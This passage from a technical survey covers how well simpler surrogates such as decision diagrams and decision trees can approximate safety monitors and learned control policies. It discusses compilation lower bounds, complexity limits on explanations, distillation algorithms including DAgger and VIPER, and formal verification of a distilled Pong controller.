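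Both proofs measure how much a single rectangle can reduce a surrogate's errors. The theorem of Bova and colleagues shows that a d-DNNF with K gates divides the readings it accepts into at most K balanced rectangles that don't overlap. A surrogate that accepts nothing errs on every reading that f accepts. Adding a rectangle corrects the errors on the readings in it that f accepts and creates errors on those that f rejects. The difference between the number of errors corrected and the number created, as a share of all 2ⁿ readings, is the discrepancy of f on the rectangle.

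Because the rectangles don't overlap, their gains add up. Let |f| be the number of readings that f accepts, and suppose no rectangle gains more than Δ readings. K rectangles then leave at least |f| − KΔ errors. A strong approximation may have at most ε|f| errors, so

K ≥ (1 − ε)|f| / Δ.

For a weak approximation, the same argument gives K ≥ (|f| − ε2ⁿ) / Δ. If f accepts fewer than ε2ⁿ readings, this bound is negative and doesn't constrain K.

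The remaining step is to show that Δ is small for the codes. The inputs are split into a left and a right group. Each setting of a group makes that group's part of every equation odd or even, and the list of these results is the setting's pattern. The code accepts a reading only if both halves have the same pattern, so all settings in a rectangle without false positives must share one pattern. With m equations, the proof uses codes in which any third of the inputs produces at least 2^(m−1) equally common patterns. Each side of the rectangle therefore contains at most one in every 2^(m−1) of its group's settings, and the rectangle contains at most 2^(n−2m+2) readings.

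Mixing patterns in a rectangle doesn't increase its gain. Suppose a rectangle uses two patterns, with ten left settings and ten right settings of each. It contains 200 matching combinations and 200 mismatched ones, so its gain is zero. Either pattern alone would give a gain of 100. De Colnet and Mengel prove that a rectangle's gain is never more than the size of its largest part without false positives. The code accepts at least 2^(n−m) readings, so K is at least (1 − ε)2^m / 4.

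### What the lower bounds leave open

With m = n/100, this bound becomes large only for functions with thousands of inputs. At ε = 50%, the bound is 128 gates for 1,000 inputs and about 140 trillion for 5,000. For a monitor with 100 inputs, it is below one gate. The constants in the proof for weak approximation are far smaller, and that bound gives no useful number for fewer than a trillion inputs. Both theorems assume that all readings are equally likely, which is rarely true of a plant or an aircraft.

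A code with fifty equations in 5,000 inputs fits in about 31 kB, and checking a reading takes fifty parity computations. Counting the accepted readings is also easy, because r independent equations leave exactly 2^(n−r) of them and standard linear algebra finds r quickly. Each equation has an OBDD of at most 10,001 nodes. The theorem rules out merging the fifty diagrams into a single d-DNNF of manageable size, even with errors, but an auditor could use them separately. The functions that are hard to approximate weakly can also be described briefly, by the list of pairs, and the same kind of algebra counts their accepted readings. The theorems therefore limit what one language can represent compactly, but they do not rule out other compact descriptions.

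They also do not rule out a small conservative surrogate. Suppose the readings in the code with fifty equations are the unsafe ones. An OBDD can track ten independent equations with at most 1,024 nodes per input, or about five million in total, and block whenever all ten hold. It has no misses and blocks one reading in 1,024. Its strong error is enormous because that measure compares false alarms with unsafe readings, which they outnumber by at least 500 billion to one. A plant's operators would instead compare false alarms with normal operation, and if they can tolerate a stop on 0.1% of readings, they have no reason to care about that ratio.

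The proofs also depend on determinism. In a plain DNNF, rectangles can overlap and share false positives, so their gains can't simply be summed. De Colnet and Mengel leave the DNNF case open.

### Weighted sums and Bayesian classifiers

Suppose a monitor adds up the cooling capacities of the working pumps and blocks when the total is too low. Computer scientists call this kind of test a knapsack function. Exact OBDDs for some knapsack functions grow almost exponentially. Gopalan, Klivans and Meka (2010), in *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs*, show that an approximate OBDD of polynomial size always exists and give a fast method for building it.

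An exact diagram keeps a running total, with one node for every total that is possible after each input. Gopalan and colleagues merge neighbouring totals, working backwards from the last input so that at each node they already know what share of the possible continuations leads to "block". This share falls as the total rises, and they start a new group whenever it has dropped by a factor of about 1 + δ/n. They then treat every total in a group as the smallest one in it. Rounding down understates the cooling, so the surrogate blocks everything the original blocks. Over n inputs the factors multiply to at most 1 + δ, so the number of extra blocked readings is at most δ times the number of unsafe ones.

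The result is both a strong approximation and a conservative surrogate. For 100 inputs and δ = 10%, the grouping rule produces a diagram with fewer than four million nodes, while the general upper bound for an exact diagram is on the order of 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵). The guarantee also holds for some non-uniform distributions, including any in which the inputs are independent.

The direction of the rounding matters because, if "accept" meant "allow", the same method would turn every error into a miss. The engineer therefore has to define the unsafe readings as the accepted ones, which is always possible with a weighted sum. For example, "the load is at least 80 out of 100" is the same condition as "the unused capacity is at most 20".

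Merging works here because the totals are ordered. Any continuation that leads to "block" from a higher total also does so from a lower one, so neighbouring nodes accept nearly the same continuations. In a linear code, two nodes with different patterns have no accepted continuation in common, and merging them creates many errors. A monitor with several limits is harder to approximate because the combined totals no longer have a single order. Gopalan and colleagues say it is unclear whether a small strong approximation even exists in that case. They also give an algorithm that builds a diagram only by querying the original. It handles any function of a fixed number of weighted sums, but it gives only a weak guarantee, which assumes uniform readings.

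A naive Bayes classifier also reduces to a weighted sum, because the logarithm of its odds has one term for each feature. Chubarian and Turán, in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, extend the method to tree-augmented classifiers, where each feature may also depend on one other feature, as pressure may depend on temperature. The sum then has terms for pairs of features, so the diagram's nodes must record a feature's value until every feature paired with it has been tested. If the features are tested in a good order, the nodes never have to record more than 2 log₃ n values at once, where n is the number of features. For 81 features, that limit is eight.

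Chubarian and Turán measure the error under the input distribution that the classifier implies. If real inputs follow a different distribution, the false-alarm rate may exceed the theorem's bound. Misses remain impossible as long as the accepted class is the unsafe one, because the surrogate accepts every input that the original accepts.

*Approximating bounded tree-width Bayesian network classifiers with OBDD* (2020) covers classifiers with more complex dependencies between features. Tree-width k measures this complexity and is 1 when the dependencies form a tree. Chubarian, Joyce and Turán (2025) state in *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* that the diagram's size is polynomial in nᵏ, 1/ε and the number of digits in the probabilities. This is manageable for small k but soon becomes impractical as k grows.

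Unless P = NP, no fast method can produce strong approximations for all sums with pair terms when the tangle has no limit. A strong approximation with ε below 1 accepts at least one input exactly when the original does, so an OBDD that strongly approximates the monitor would immediately show whether the monitor ever blocks. That question is NP-complete for sums with arbitrary pair terms. Chubarian and colleagues conclude that only additive guarantees, which correspond to weak approximation, are realistic for such sums.

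A compiler can also compute an error bound after compilation instead of guaranteeing an ε in advance. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* describes a method that enumerates accepted readings up to a fixed budget and derives two d-DNNF circuits from them, one for a lower bound and one for an upper bound. The true value provably lies between the bounds, though the interval may be wide.

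### When a shallow tree is enough

Most surrogates that people read are decision trees, and allowing a few errors may barely shrink a tree. Parity on twenty inputs is an example. If a path skips any input, its leaf is wrong on half the readings that reach it, so a tree with 1% error must still test all twenty inputs for 98% of readings. It therefore needs nearly as many leaves as the exact tree.

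In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024), Bressan and colleagues ask when trees built from a given set of simple tests can approximate a target, and they measure a tree's complexity by its depth. They prove that exactly one of three things is true for any target and set of tests:

- The trees cannot approximate the target to arbitrary accuracy.
- They can, but no formula bounds the necessary depth from the accuracy alone for every distribution.
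- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

Even a weak general bound on the depth implies a constant bound, so there is no middle case in which the depth grows slowly and predictably as the accuracy improves.

A disc-shaped unsafe region illustrates the difference between the last two cases. Suppose positions within 100 metres of an obstacle are unsafe, and each test in the tree checks which side of a straight line the vehicle is on. For any one distribution of positions, a tree with enough lines can reach any accuracy below 100%. But a distribution could consist of 2k positions around the edge of the disc, alternately just inside and just outside it. Each line separates the two positions in at most two neighbouring pairs, so a tree needs at least k lines to classify every position correctly. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no fixed depth works for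 every distribution.

If the vehicle is never between 100 and 110 metres from the obstacle, an octagon around the disc classifies every position correctly, however the vehicle's other positions are distributed. If this empty margin is only one metre wide, a regular polygon needs at least 23 sides. A controller that takes the shortest safe path would keep the vehicle close to the 100-metre line, so positions that are hard to classify may be common in closed loop. Even without a margin, the octagon's only errors are false alarms, all within about 108 metres of the obstacle. It covers 5.5% more area than the disc.

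The theorem is not very informative about monitors with a fixed number of yes/no inputs. A tree of depth twenty can represent any function of twenty such inputs exactly, so every monitor with twenty inputs belongs to the third case, even parity, whose tree has about a million leaves. Depth measures how many tests a reader must follow for one decision, so a tree with low depth can still be very large.

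*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which a network with one hidden layer imitates a tree. The tree blocks inputs inside a box, such as a range of temperatures combined with a range of pressures. The network's weights would need an infinite total size to output exactly 1 inside the box and 0 outside, even with unlimited neurons. But Kumar constructs a smooth score that needs only a finite total and reaches 1 exactly inside the box, so a cutoff at 1 reproduces every decision of the tree. Two models can therefore agree on every decision while their scores differ considerably. A surrogate that matches a monitor perfectly at one cutoff may stop matching it if an operator lowers the cutoff to make the monitor more cautious.

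## Limits on short explanations and the cost of finding and checking them

The lower bounds for circuits each apply to one representation language. Some researchers have looked for limits that hold for any form of explanation, measuring an explanation by the length of a computer program that does the same job.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on every input. Changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant, because a program can include an interpreter for another language. No algorithm can compute K(f) in general, but the length of any program that computes f is an upper bound.

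The chemical plant monitor blocks 100 of 1,048,576 readings. Listing the blocked readings takes 100 × 20 = 2,000 bits, or about 1,475 with an encoding that ignores their order. No program can do much better than that if the readings follow no pattern, but one line of code is enough if they are the first hundred in numerical order.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates the model f. He proves that if K(g), the length of the shortest program for g, is below K(f) by more than a constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. If g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). The result therefore follows from the definition of K, even without the constant.

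This limit resembles Rudin's remark that explanations must be wrong, but K(f) measures the complexity of the function, not of the network that computes it. A network with millions of weights can compute a simple function, which has a short and exact explanation. For example, one of the compiled Bayesian classifiers has an exact circuit with five nodes.

The theorem also guarantees only that there is at least one error. It doesn't determine where errors fall, so it doesn't distinguish between programs that fail differently. For the plant monitor, "never block" is a very short program with 100 misses, a program that lists 99 of the 100 blocked readings has one miss, and a short program that blocks too much has only false alarms.

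Rao concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error all at once. This conclusion depends on measuring error by the worst input, where a single wrong yes/no answer counts as total failure. If a regulator accepts errors on a small share of inputs, the theorem rules out nothing, because one wrong answer in a million is still 99.9999% fidelity. Rao also asserts in the proof that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap in complexity grows, but the bound used there doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

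Counting the possible short programs gives a stronger result for random functions. There are so few that, for nearly every function of twenty yes/no inputs, every program of up to about 189,000 bits errs on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao states this for programs almost as long as the full table of 1,048,576 answers, which is too strong, because a program that stores three quarters of the table and answers "no" elsewhere errs on only about an eighth of the inputs. Engineers design safety mechanisms to follow some pattern, so these mechanisms are not typical random functions.

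### Performance, faithfulness and length

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the picture. They define a completely faithful explanation as a text from which a fixed program can compute, to any precision, the probability of each of the AI's possible outputs. For an input x and a correct output y, they prove that

−log Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

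- Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI assigns to the correct output. Its negative logarithm is the log perplexity, which is small when the AI performs well.
- ℓ is the maximum length of the explanation in bits, counting every character at the length of the longest character code.
- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x.
- c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

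The same inequality holds for averages over the inputs and outputs that occur in the environment.

The proof uses the explanation to build a program for y. Given x, a computer with the explanation can calculate the probability of every output and assign shorter codewords to likelier ones. The codeword for y takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the codeword together are enough to reconstruct y, so their combined length can't be much less than C(y|x). The logarithmic term accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

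Suppose the correct answer to a prompt has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the AI assigns it a probability of 2^(−2,000). Ignoring the small terms, a faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on that prompt needs at least 8,000 bits, or about 1,140 characters at seven bits each, which is less than a page. C(y|x) is never much larger than the length of y, so the inequality never requires the explanation for one answer to be much longer than the answer. When the output is only "block" or "allow", C(y|x) is at most a small constant, so the inequality sets almost no minimum length for the explanation.

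The requirement grows when one explanation has to cover many decisions. All 1,048,576 readings of the plant monitor can be treated as a single input, with the list of correct decisions as the output. If the 100 blocked readings follow no pattern, this list has a complexity of about 1,475 bits. A monitor that is certain and correct about every reading has a log perplexity of zero, so its explanation needs about 1,475 bits. A monitor that ignores its sensors and always reports a 100 in 1,048,576 chance of danger can be explained completely in one line, but its log perplexity over the whole list is about 1,480 bits.

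Those 1,480 bits average only 0.0014 bits per reading. The second monitor therefore looks almost perfect when measured by average log perplexity, although it can't distinguish dangerous readings from harmless ones. This measure has the same weakness as fidelity.

Suzuki and Wang describe the result as a conflict between four conditions: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. They use shortness as a proxy for interpretability because a text that is too long to read can't be interpretable. They argue that in most applications people can't change the environment and don't want to give up performance or interpretability, so they have to give up complete faithfulness. When a simpler surrogate replaces the original system, users may give up some performance instead, and the explanation can be completely faithful to the system that runs.

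Outputs are "complex" here if they have no short description. Fair coin tosses are complex in this sense, but the predictor's log perplexity is equally large, so the explanation can still be short. "Each toss is heads half the time" completely explains the best possible predictor. The conflict arises when outputs are predictable and yet complex, as with a long, arbitrary list of facts that the AI has memorised. Suzuki and Wang can't replace C(y|x) with entropy, the standard measure of randomness, because the log perplexity is already at least as large as the entropy on average, so the inequality would hold even with an explanation of length zero.

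Nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment such as human conversation. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that it is high, citing the inadequate quality of text generation before large language models. They also point out that a model's code and weights are a completely faithful explanation. The weights of a model with 7 billion four-bit parameters take up 28 billion bits, while a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits of English a year. But this is an upper bound on the length of the shortest faithful explanation, which could be far shorter.

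### Explaining only the part that matters

Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application. Rao formalises a similar idea as a "purpose-specific" requirement, which specifies the relevant inputs, the tolerable error on them, the acceptable kinds of explanation and their maximum complexity.

A relevant part of a mechanism's behavior can be much simpler than the whole. Suppose a monitor has an overpressure sensor and twenty others. It always blocks when the overpressure sensor is on, and otherwise it looks up the answer in a table with no pattern. A complete explanation needs about a million bits, but "overpressure means block" exactly describes what the monitor does for half the possible readings.

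An engineer who gives only that explanation assumes that overpressure is the danger that matters. The table may contain the only protection against a leak, and a reader of the short explanation couldn't tell. A surrogate that keeps the overpressure rule and allows everything else would match the explanation but miss every leak.

The advice works best when people can define the danger without consulting the original mechanism. For example, if the rule is "The tank must never fall below one litre", an engineer can look for the part of the controller that enforces it. The advice is much less useful for a classifier that screens conversations for dangerous content. Developers train such a classifier because nobody can write a short rule that separates dangerous conversations from harmless ones. If the classifier itself is the best available account of what is dangerous, choosing the important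 part already requires much of the knowledge that the explanation was supposed to provide.

### The cost of asking questions

A short explanation may exist and still take too long to find. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about three kinds of model with yes/no inputs and outputs:

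- **Free binary decision diagrams** are flowcharts that never test the same input twice on a path. They include decision trees and OBDDs.
- **Perceptrons** compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold.
- **ReLU networks** are neural networks whose internal neurons output a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Their results use four classes of hard problems. In an NP-complete problem, every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in polynomial time, but nobody knows how to find one quickly in all cases. In a coNP-complete problem, every "no" has such a proof, for example a counterexample. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is believed to be harder, because even checking a proposed solution can be coNP-complete. A #P-complete problem asks how many solutions there are, which is believed to be harder than the other three.

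| Question about a decision | Diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs reverse it? | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| Do these input values guarantee it? | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer of the input values guarantee it? | NP-complete | Quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give "yes"? | Quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

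The third row is consistent with the fast procedure of Huang and colleagues, which finds a set from which no input can be removed. A different set may still be smaller, and finding the smallest one is the hard problem. In the last row, the exact count for a perceptron is hard to compute, but the method of Gopalan and colleagues quickly gives a close approximation.

*Even-if Explanations* (2024) reports a similar pattern for finding how many inputs can change at once without altering the decision. This is quick to compute for diagrams and perceptrons, but NP-complete for neural networks.

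These classes describe the hardest cases, so a particular network may be easy to analyse. The measure used by Barceló and colleagues concerns computational work, not whether people can read the model, and they don't claim that it is the right definition of interpretability.

The choice of relevant inputs also affects how hard it is to find and check an explanation. A sufficient set of input values must guarantee the decision for every setting of the other inputs, including settings that never occur in practice. An auditor may prefer to consider only realistic inputs and use a second model to recognise them. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that if this second model is a neural network, the problem generally becomes as hard as it would be for a neural network, even when the model under study is a simple diagram or perceptron, because finding a realistic counterexample requires searching for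 inputs that the network accepts.

Explaining only the relevant readings takes little computation when those readings are simple to define. For example, if the auditor considers only readings with the overpressure sensor on, fixing that sensor leaves a smaller diagram, and the quick methods still work. But if a neural network is needed to recognise the relevant readings, a readable surrogate may offer no computational advantage over the original network.

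### Finding the smallest tree and checking it

Finding the smallest decision tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard. Boix-Adserà (2024) notes in *Towards a theory of model distillation* that this remains true even when the tree may make some errors, or when the algorithm can query a network on any input it chooses. So if a search finds only a large tree, a smaller one may still exist.

Checking a finished surrogate is also hard. The table shows that it is coNP-complete to decide whether certain input values guarantee a network's decision. Fixing those inputs produces a smaller network, and the decision is guaranteed exactly when this network gives the same answer for every setting of the remaining inputs, making it equivalent to a decision tree with a single leaf. Checking whether a tree equals a network is therefore at least as hard, even for a tree with only one leaf.

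The same applies to misses. "Never block" has no misses exactly when the network never blocks, so checking even this surrogate can require a search through all inputs. For a larger tree, an auditor can check each "allow" leaf for inputs that the network blocks. A tree with fifty such leaves requires fifty checks, each of which may be hard. Finding one blocked input at any of these leaves shows that the tree has a miss, but failing to find one does not prove that there are none unless the search was complete.

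### When a network's internal features help

Boix-Adserà studies cases in which distillation is much easier than these general results suggest. He formalizes the task as PAC-distillation, in which an algorithm receives a source model f and samples from an unknown distribution D. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a surrogate from a chosen class, such as small decision trees, that is a weak ε-approximation of f under D.

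In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, an algorithm receives only examples and their labels. A distillation algorithm also receives the source model, including its weights.

Being able to query a network can greatly reduce the work of learning what it computes. Suppose a network has 100 input variables but its answer depends on only five of them. Learning such a function from noisy examples is conjectured to take on the order of 100⁵, or ten billion, steps. With access to the network, an algorithm can start from two sets of input values that receive different answers and repeatedly change half of the values that still differ. About seven evaluations are enough to find one variable that matters. Ignoring constant factors, the full procedure takes fewer than 200 evaluations for a 1% chance of failure. But the number grows with 2ᵏ, where k is the number of relevant variables, so a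 monitor that uses all twenty of its sensors would need millions of evaluations.

Finding a surrogate takes few samples when the class of surrogates can match every source model to any desired accuracy. Boix-Adserà proves that the number is on the order of log(1/δ)/ε, however large the classes are. For ε = 1% and δ = 1%, this is about 460, ignoring the constant. The plant monitor needs a much smaller ε, because a surrogate that never blocks already has an error below 0.01%. Allowing at most five errors among all the readings takes about 966,000 samples by this formula, nearly as many as there are readings. The theorem also doesn't provide a fast algorithm. If no surrogate in the class can match the source, finding the best available one may take far more samples, and in some cases no finite number is enough.

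Boix-Adserà gives a fast algorithm for decision trees that uses the network's activations, which are the numbers its internal neurons produce. The algorithm assumes that the network already computes a small tree. It also assumes that each of the tree's intermediate steps equals a weighted sum of the activations on every input, with a limit on the size of the weights. For the reactor monitor, those steps include "hot", "hot and high" and "hot and not high". This second assumption is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, which also motivates some research on circuits inside neural networks.

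The algorithm begins with an empty path and extends it by every possible test. For each candidate, it fits a weighted sum to the activations and discards the candidate if the fit is poor. It then extends the remaining paths in the same way. The list stays manageable because a network can't represent too many paths with small weights. The algorithm then assembles the paths into the tree that agrees best with the network on the sampled inputs. Its running time is polynomial when all inputs are equally likely, but for other distributions it can double with each level of the tree.

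To test the assumption, Boix-Adserà trained networks to imitate random trees with 100 yes/no inputs, using five trees at each depth from two to five, then tried to recover the trees. At depth five, keeping only ten candidates at each level gave trees that were correct on 69% to 81% of inputs. With 1,000 candidates, four trees reached 100% after rounding and the fifth reached 97%. In these runs, the algorithm examined about 539,000 of the roughly 2.5 billion possible paths.

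The remaining 3% may all come from one wrong leaf, since a leaf at depth five receives one in 32 of all possible inputs, or 3.1%. If that leaf ought to block its inputs, the surrogate lets all of them through.

These experiments used networks trained on small trees, so the main assumption was plausible from the start. As Boix-Adserà acknowledges, many networks compute functions that no small tree can match, and he hopes to extend the approach to other kinds of surrogate. Even when a network does contain a small tree, the theorem guarantees only a low error rate under D, so some misses may remain. To confirm that the extracted tree and the network agree on every input, an auditor must still solve the coNP-complete checking problem.

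## Experiments that distil learned policies into decision trees

Boix-Adserà's guarantee covers inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution. When a surrogate acts in closed loop, its mistakes change which states it reaches, so its fidelity on the states its teacher visited may be a poor guide to its behavior.

### Imitation from fixed data

The simplest way to distil a policy is behaviour cloning, which involves running the teacher, recording each state with the action the teacher chose, and training the surrogate on these pairs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how badly this can fail. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the surrogate disagrees with the teacher on a share ε of the teacher's states. The surrogate's total penalty then exceeds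 the teacher's by at most T²ε. This is because the surrogate makes about Tε mistakes along the teacher's route, and each can spoil up to T remaining steps. With 1,000 steps and 99.9% fidelity, the bound is 1,000, which is the highest total penalty possible, so it guarantees nothing.

Errors do grow this fast in some tasks. Suppose a program has to repeat a bit 100 times by copying its own last output, and each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong. If someone corrected the program after every step, it would make one mistake on average. Without corrections, a wrong copy makes every later output wrong until a second wrong copy flips the bit back, and a formula that Ross and colleagues cite for a sequence-prediction task gives about 29 mistakes.

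Ross and colleagues saw the problem in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, they trained a simple controller on a human player's laps around a track that floats in space. Training on more laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the human's laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the surrogate had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle and often got stuck there.

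Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that, with a suitable training loss, the reward lost by copying a deterministic teacher can grow linearly with the number of steps T instead of quadratically. Their main results assume that some surrogate in the chosen class matches the teacher exactly, which is seldom true when a small tree copies a neural network. For robot policies, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors played a significant role only with the smallest training set, of 100 demonstrations. In distillation, a teacher network can label as many states as engineers can simulate, so the surrogate's size often limits its accuracy more than the amount of data does.

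### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The teacher drives, and a first surrogate learns from the recorded states and actions.
2. The surrogate drives, and the teacher labels every state the surrogate reaches with the action it would have taken there.
3. The new pairs join the old ones, and a new surrogate learns from the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineer keeps the surrogate that does best in validation.

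The training data therefore gradually include situations caused by the surrogate's own mistakes. With one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

DAgger's guarantee depends on a number u, the most that one departure from the teacher's action can reduce performance if the teacher takes over again immediately. If the surrogate chooses the actions for the first t steps and the teacher chooses the rest, increasing t by one affects performance only when the two disagree at that step, and then reduces it by at most u. Over T steps, the surrogate therefore performs worse than the teacher by at most uTε, where ε here is the rate of disagreement on the surrogate's own states.

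If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows linearly with T. With 1,000 steps, 99.9% fidelity and u = 5, the loss is at most 5. But if one wrong action drops a pole or drives a car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again 1,000. DAgger trains the surrogate on the right states but doesn't prioritize the critical ones.

### How VIPER weights its training data

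Bastani and colleagues designed an algorithm called VIPER that does prioritise critical states. It uses the teacher's estimates of how much each action is worth. V(s) is the total reward the teacher expects from state s onwards. Q(s,a) is the total if the controller takes action a once in state s and the teacher chooses every action after that. The difference V(s) − Q(s,a) is the price of taking action a. Each round of VIPER has four steps:

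1. Roll out the current tree by letting it drive for a number of episodes, and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the teacher drives instead.
2. Relabel each state with the teacher's action, and add the pairs to the dataset.
3. Draw a training sample from the whole dataset, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a), which is the price of the worst action there.
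4. Train a new tree on this sample with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree one split at a time.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation.

Suppose a controller earns one point for every step it keeps a pole upright, and 150 steps remain. If the pole is nearly vertical, the teacher can recover from any single action, so the state has zero weight and is left out of the training sample. If the pole is about to tip and the worst action would make it fall ten steps later, the weight is 150 − 10 = 140. If the worst action would lose only two points, the weight is 2. A small tree can therefore use its few leaves for states where a mistake loses many points, but it may disagree with the teacher where a mistake loses few or none. This is sensible if the tree will replace the teacher, but it makes the tree a worse description of the teacher in ordinary states.

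The surrogate should minimise the reward lost by taking its action instead of the teacher's, assuming the teacher acts from then on. Bastani and colleagues prove that the expected sum of these losses over the states the surrogate visits is exactly the reward it loses relative to the teacher. The proof switches control between the teacher and the surrogate one step at a time, as in the analysis of DAgger, but it uses each action's actual loss instead of the upper limit u. Their performance guarantee requires a convex training loss, which trees don't have, so VIPER is a heuristic for trees.

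The weights also depend on the teacher's reward, so if the reward doesn't penalise some danger, states with that danger get no extra weight for it. For teachers that don't estimate Q, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the teacher assigns to each action. A state then gets a high weight if the teacher assigns some action a very low probability, even if that action would do little harm.

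### One wrong step in a hundred

Bastani and colleagues' Theorem 2.3 concerns the task with the rules "always go left" and "always go right". An example is a corridor of cells numbered from −99 to 99, where the controller starts in cell 0 and has 300 steps. Going down from cell −98 leads to a reward of 300, and reaching cell 99 gives a reward of 299.5. There are no other rewards, and the episode ends at either end of the corridor. The teacher walks left to cell −98 and goes down.

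| Rule | Agreement with the teacher on the rule's own path | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 99 of 100 steps | 0 |
| Always go right | 1 of 100 steps | 299.5 |

"Always go left" makes its only mistake in cell −98, where it walks past the prize and loses 300 in reward. "Always go right" disagrees with the teacher in every cell from 0 to 98, but the first 98 of these disagreements lose no reward, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the prize in time. The last step, into cell 99, loses 0.5.

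The table measures fidelity on the surrogate's own states, so collecting the right states doesn't solve the problem. The ranking is the same on the teacher's states. "Always go left" is wrong in one of the 99 cells on the teacher's path, and "always go right" is wrong in all 99.

VIPER's weights wouldn't solve the problem in this task either. VIPER weights each state by the loss from the worst action, whereas the theorem uses the loss from the action the surrogate takes. Bastani and colleagues specify that trying an unavailable action ends the episode. Going down is unavailable in nearly every cell, so the worst action forfeits the full 300 almost everywhere, and cell −98 gets no more weight than its neighbours. If the surrogate had to be one of the two rules, the weighted sample would favour "always go left". The failure requires a surrogate too small for even one split, because a tree with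 one split could go left until cell −98 and then go down. But the example shows that a state can have a high weight because of an action that no reasonable surrogate would take.

### VIPER's results from 2018

Bastani and colleagues first tested VIPER on the Atari game Pong. The teacher was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q from screen images, and it averaged a perfect 21 over 50 games. Instead of images, the trees received a few numbers, including the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. The table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached each score.

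| Score in Pong | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

The last point made VIPER's tree six times larger. Even 769 nodes are too many for most people to read, but the smaller size made automatic checks faster. Measuring how far a state could change before the tree gave a different action took under 3 seconds with VIPER's tree and 36 to 40 seconds with DAgger's larger one.

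Harder control tasks needed larger trees. In half-cheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for its teacher. In cart-pole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, three nodes were enough for a perfect score. These results cover only rewards and tree sizes, so they support using the trees as replacements but don't show how faithfully the trees represent their teachers.

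### A losing state in toy Pong

Nobody had equations for how Atari Pong moves from one state to the next, so Bastani and colleagues built a simpler version that they could verify. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the controller moves a paddle eight units long along the bottom. The game ends if the paddle misses the ball. The state consists of the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities and the paddle's position.

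The teacher network averaged 250 points over 50 games, the maximum score at one point per time step. VIPER distilled it into a 31-node tree that also played perfectly, so by the usual standards of testing the tree was as good as the network.

The researchers then tried to prove that the tree never loses. They only needed to show that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies from the new position. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and the tree compares numbers with thresholds, so the claim reduces to linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The researchers gave the opposite of the claim to Z3, a program that determines whether such conditions can hold. If the opposite can't hold, the tree never loses.

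Z3 found that the decision tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The original network didn't lose from this state, so the error came from the distillation. But Bastani and colleagues point out that they had no way of knowing whether the network loses from some other state.

Either of two repairs was enough. The first added a test at the top of the tree that detects the problem region and selects a safer action there. The second lengthened the paddle from eight units to nine, which left the tree's bad choice in place but made it harmless. After each repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses as long as the ball's vertical speed stays within the assumed range. Every check took less than five seconds.

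A tree is small enough for this kind of search, and when the search finds an error, an engineer can locate the responsible branch and change it. Unlike the network, the repaired tree was proven never to lose. But the unrepaired tree would have been a misleading explanation of the network, because it had a weakness that the network didn't have.

### What ten steps of proof leave out

For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that a tree keeps the pole up for ten steps, though their test episodes lasted 200. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) later used VIPER to distil 21 new trees for the standard version of the task, with limits of 2 to 128 leaves, and tried to verify them for 200 steps. Their verifier starts with a box containing all possible starting states. At each step, it splits the box wherever the tree's action changes and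 calculates where each piece can go. It rounds outwards, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

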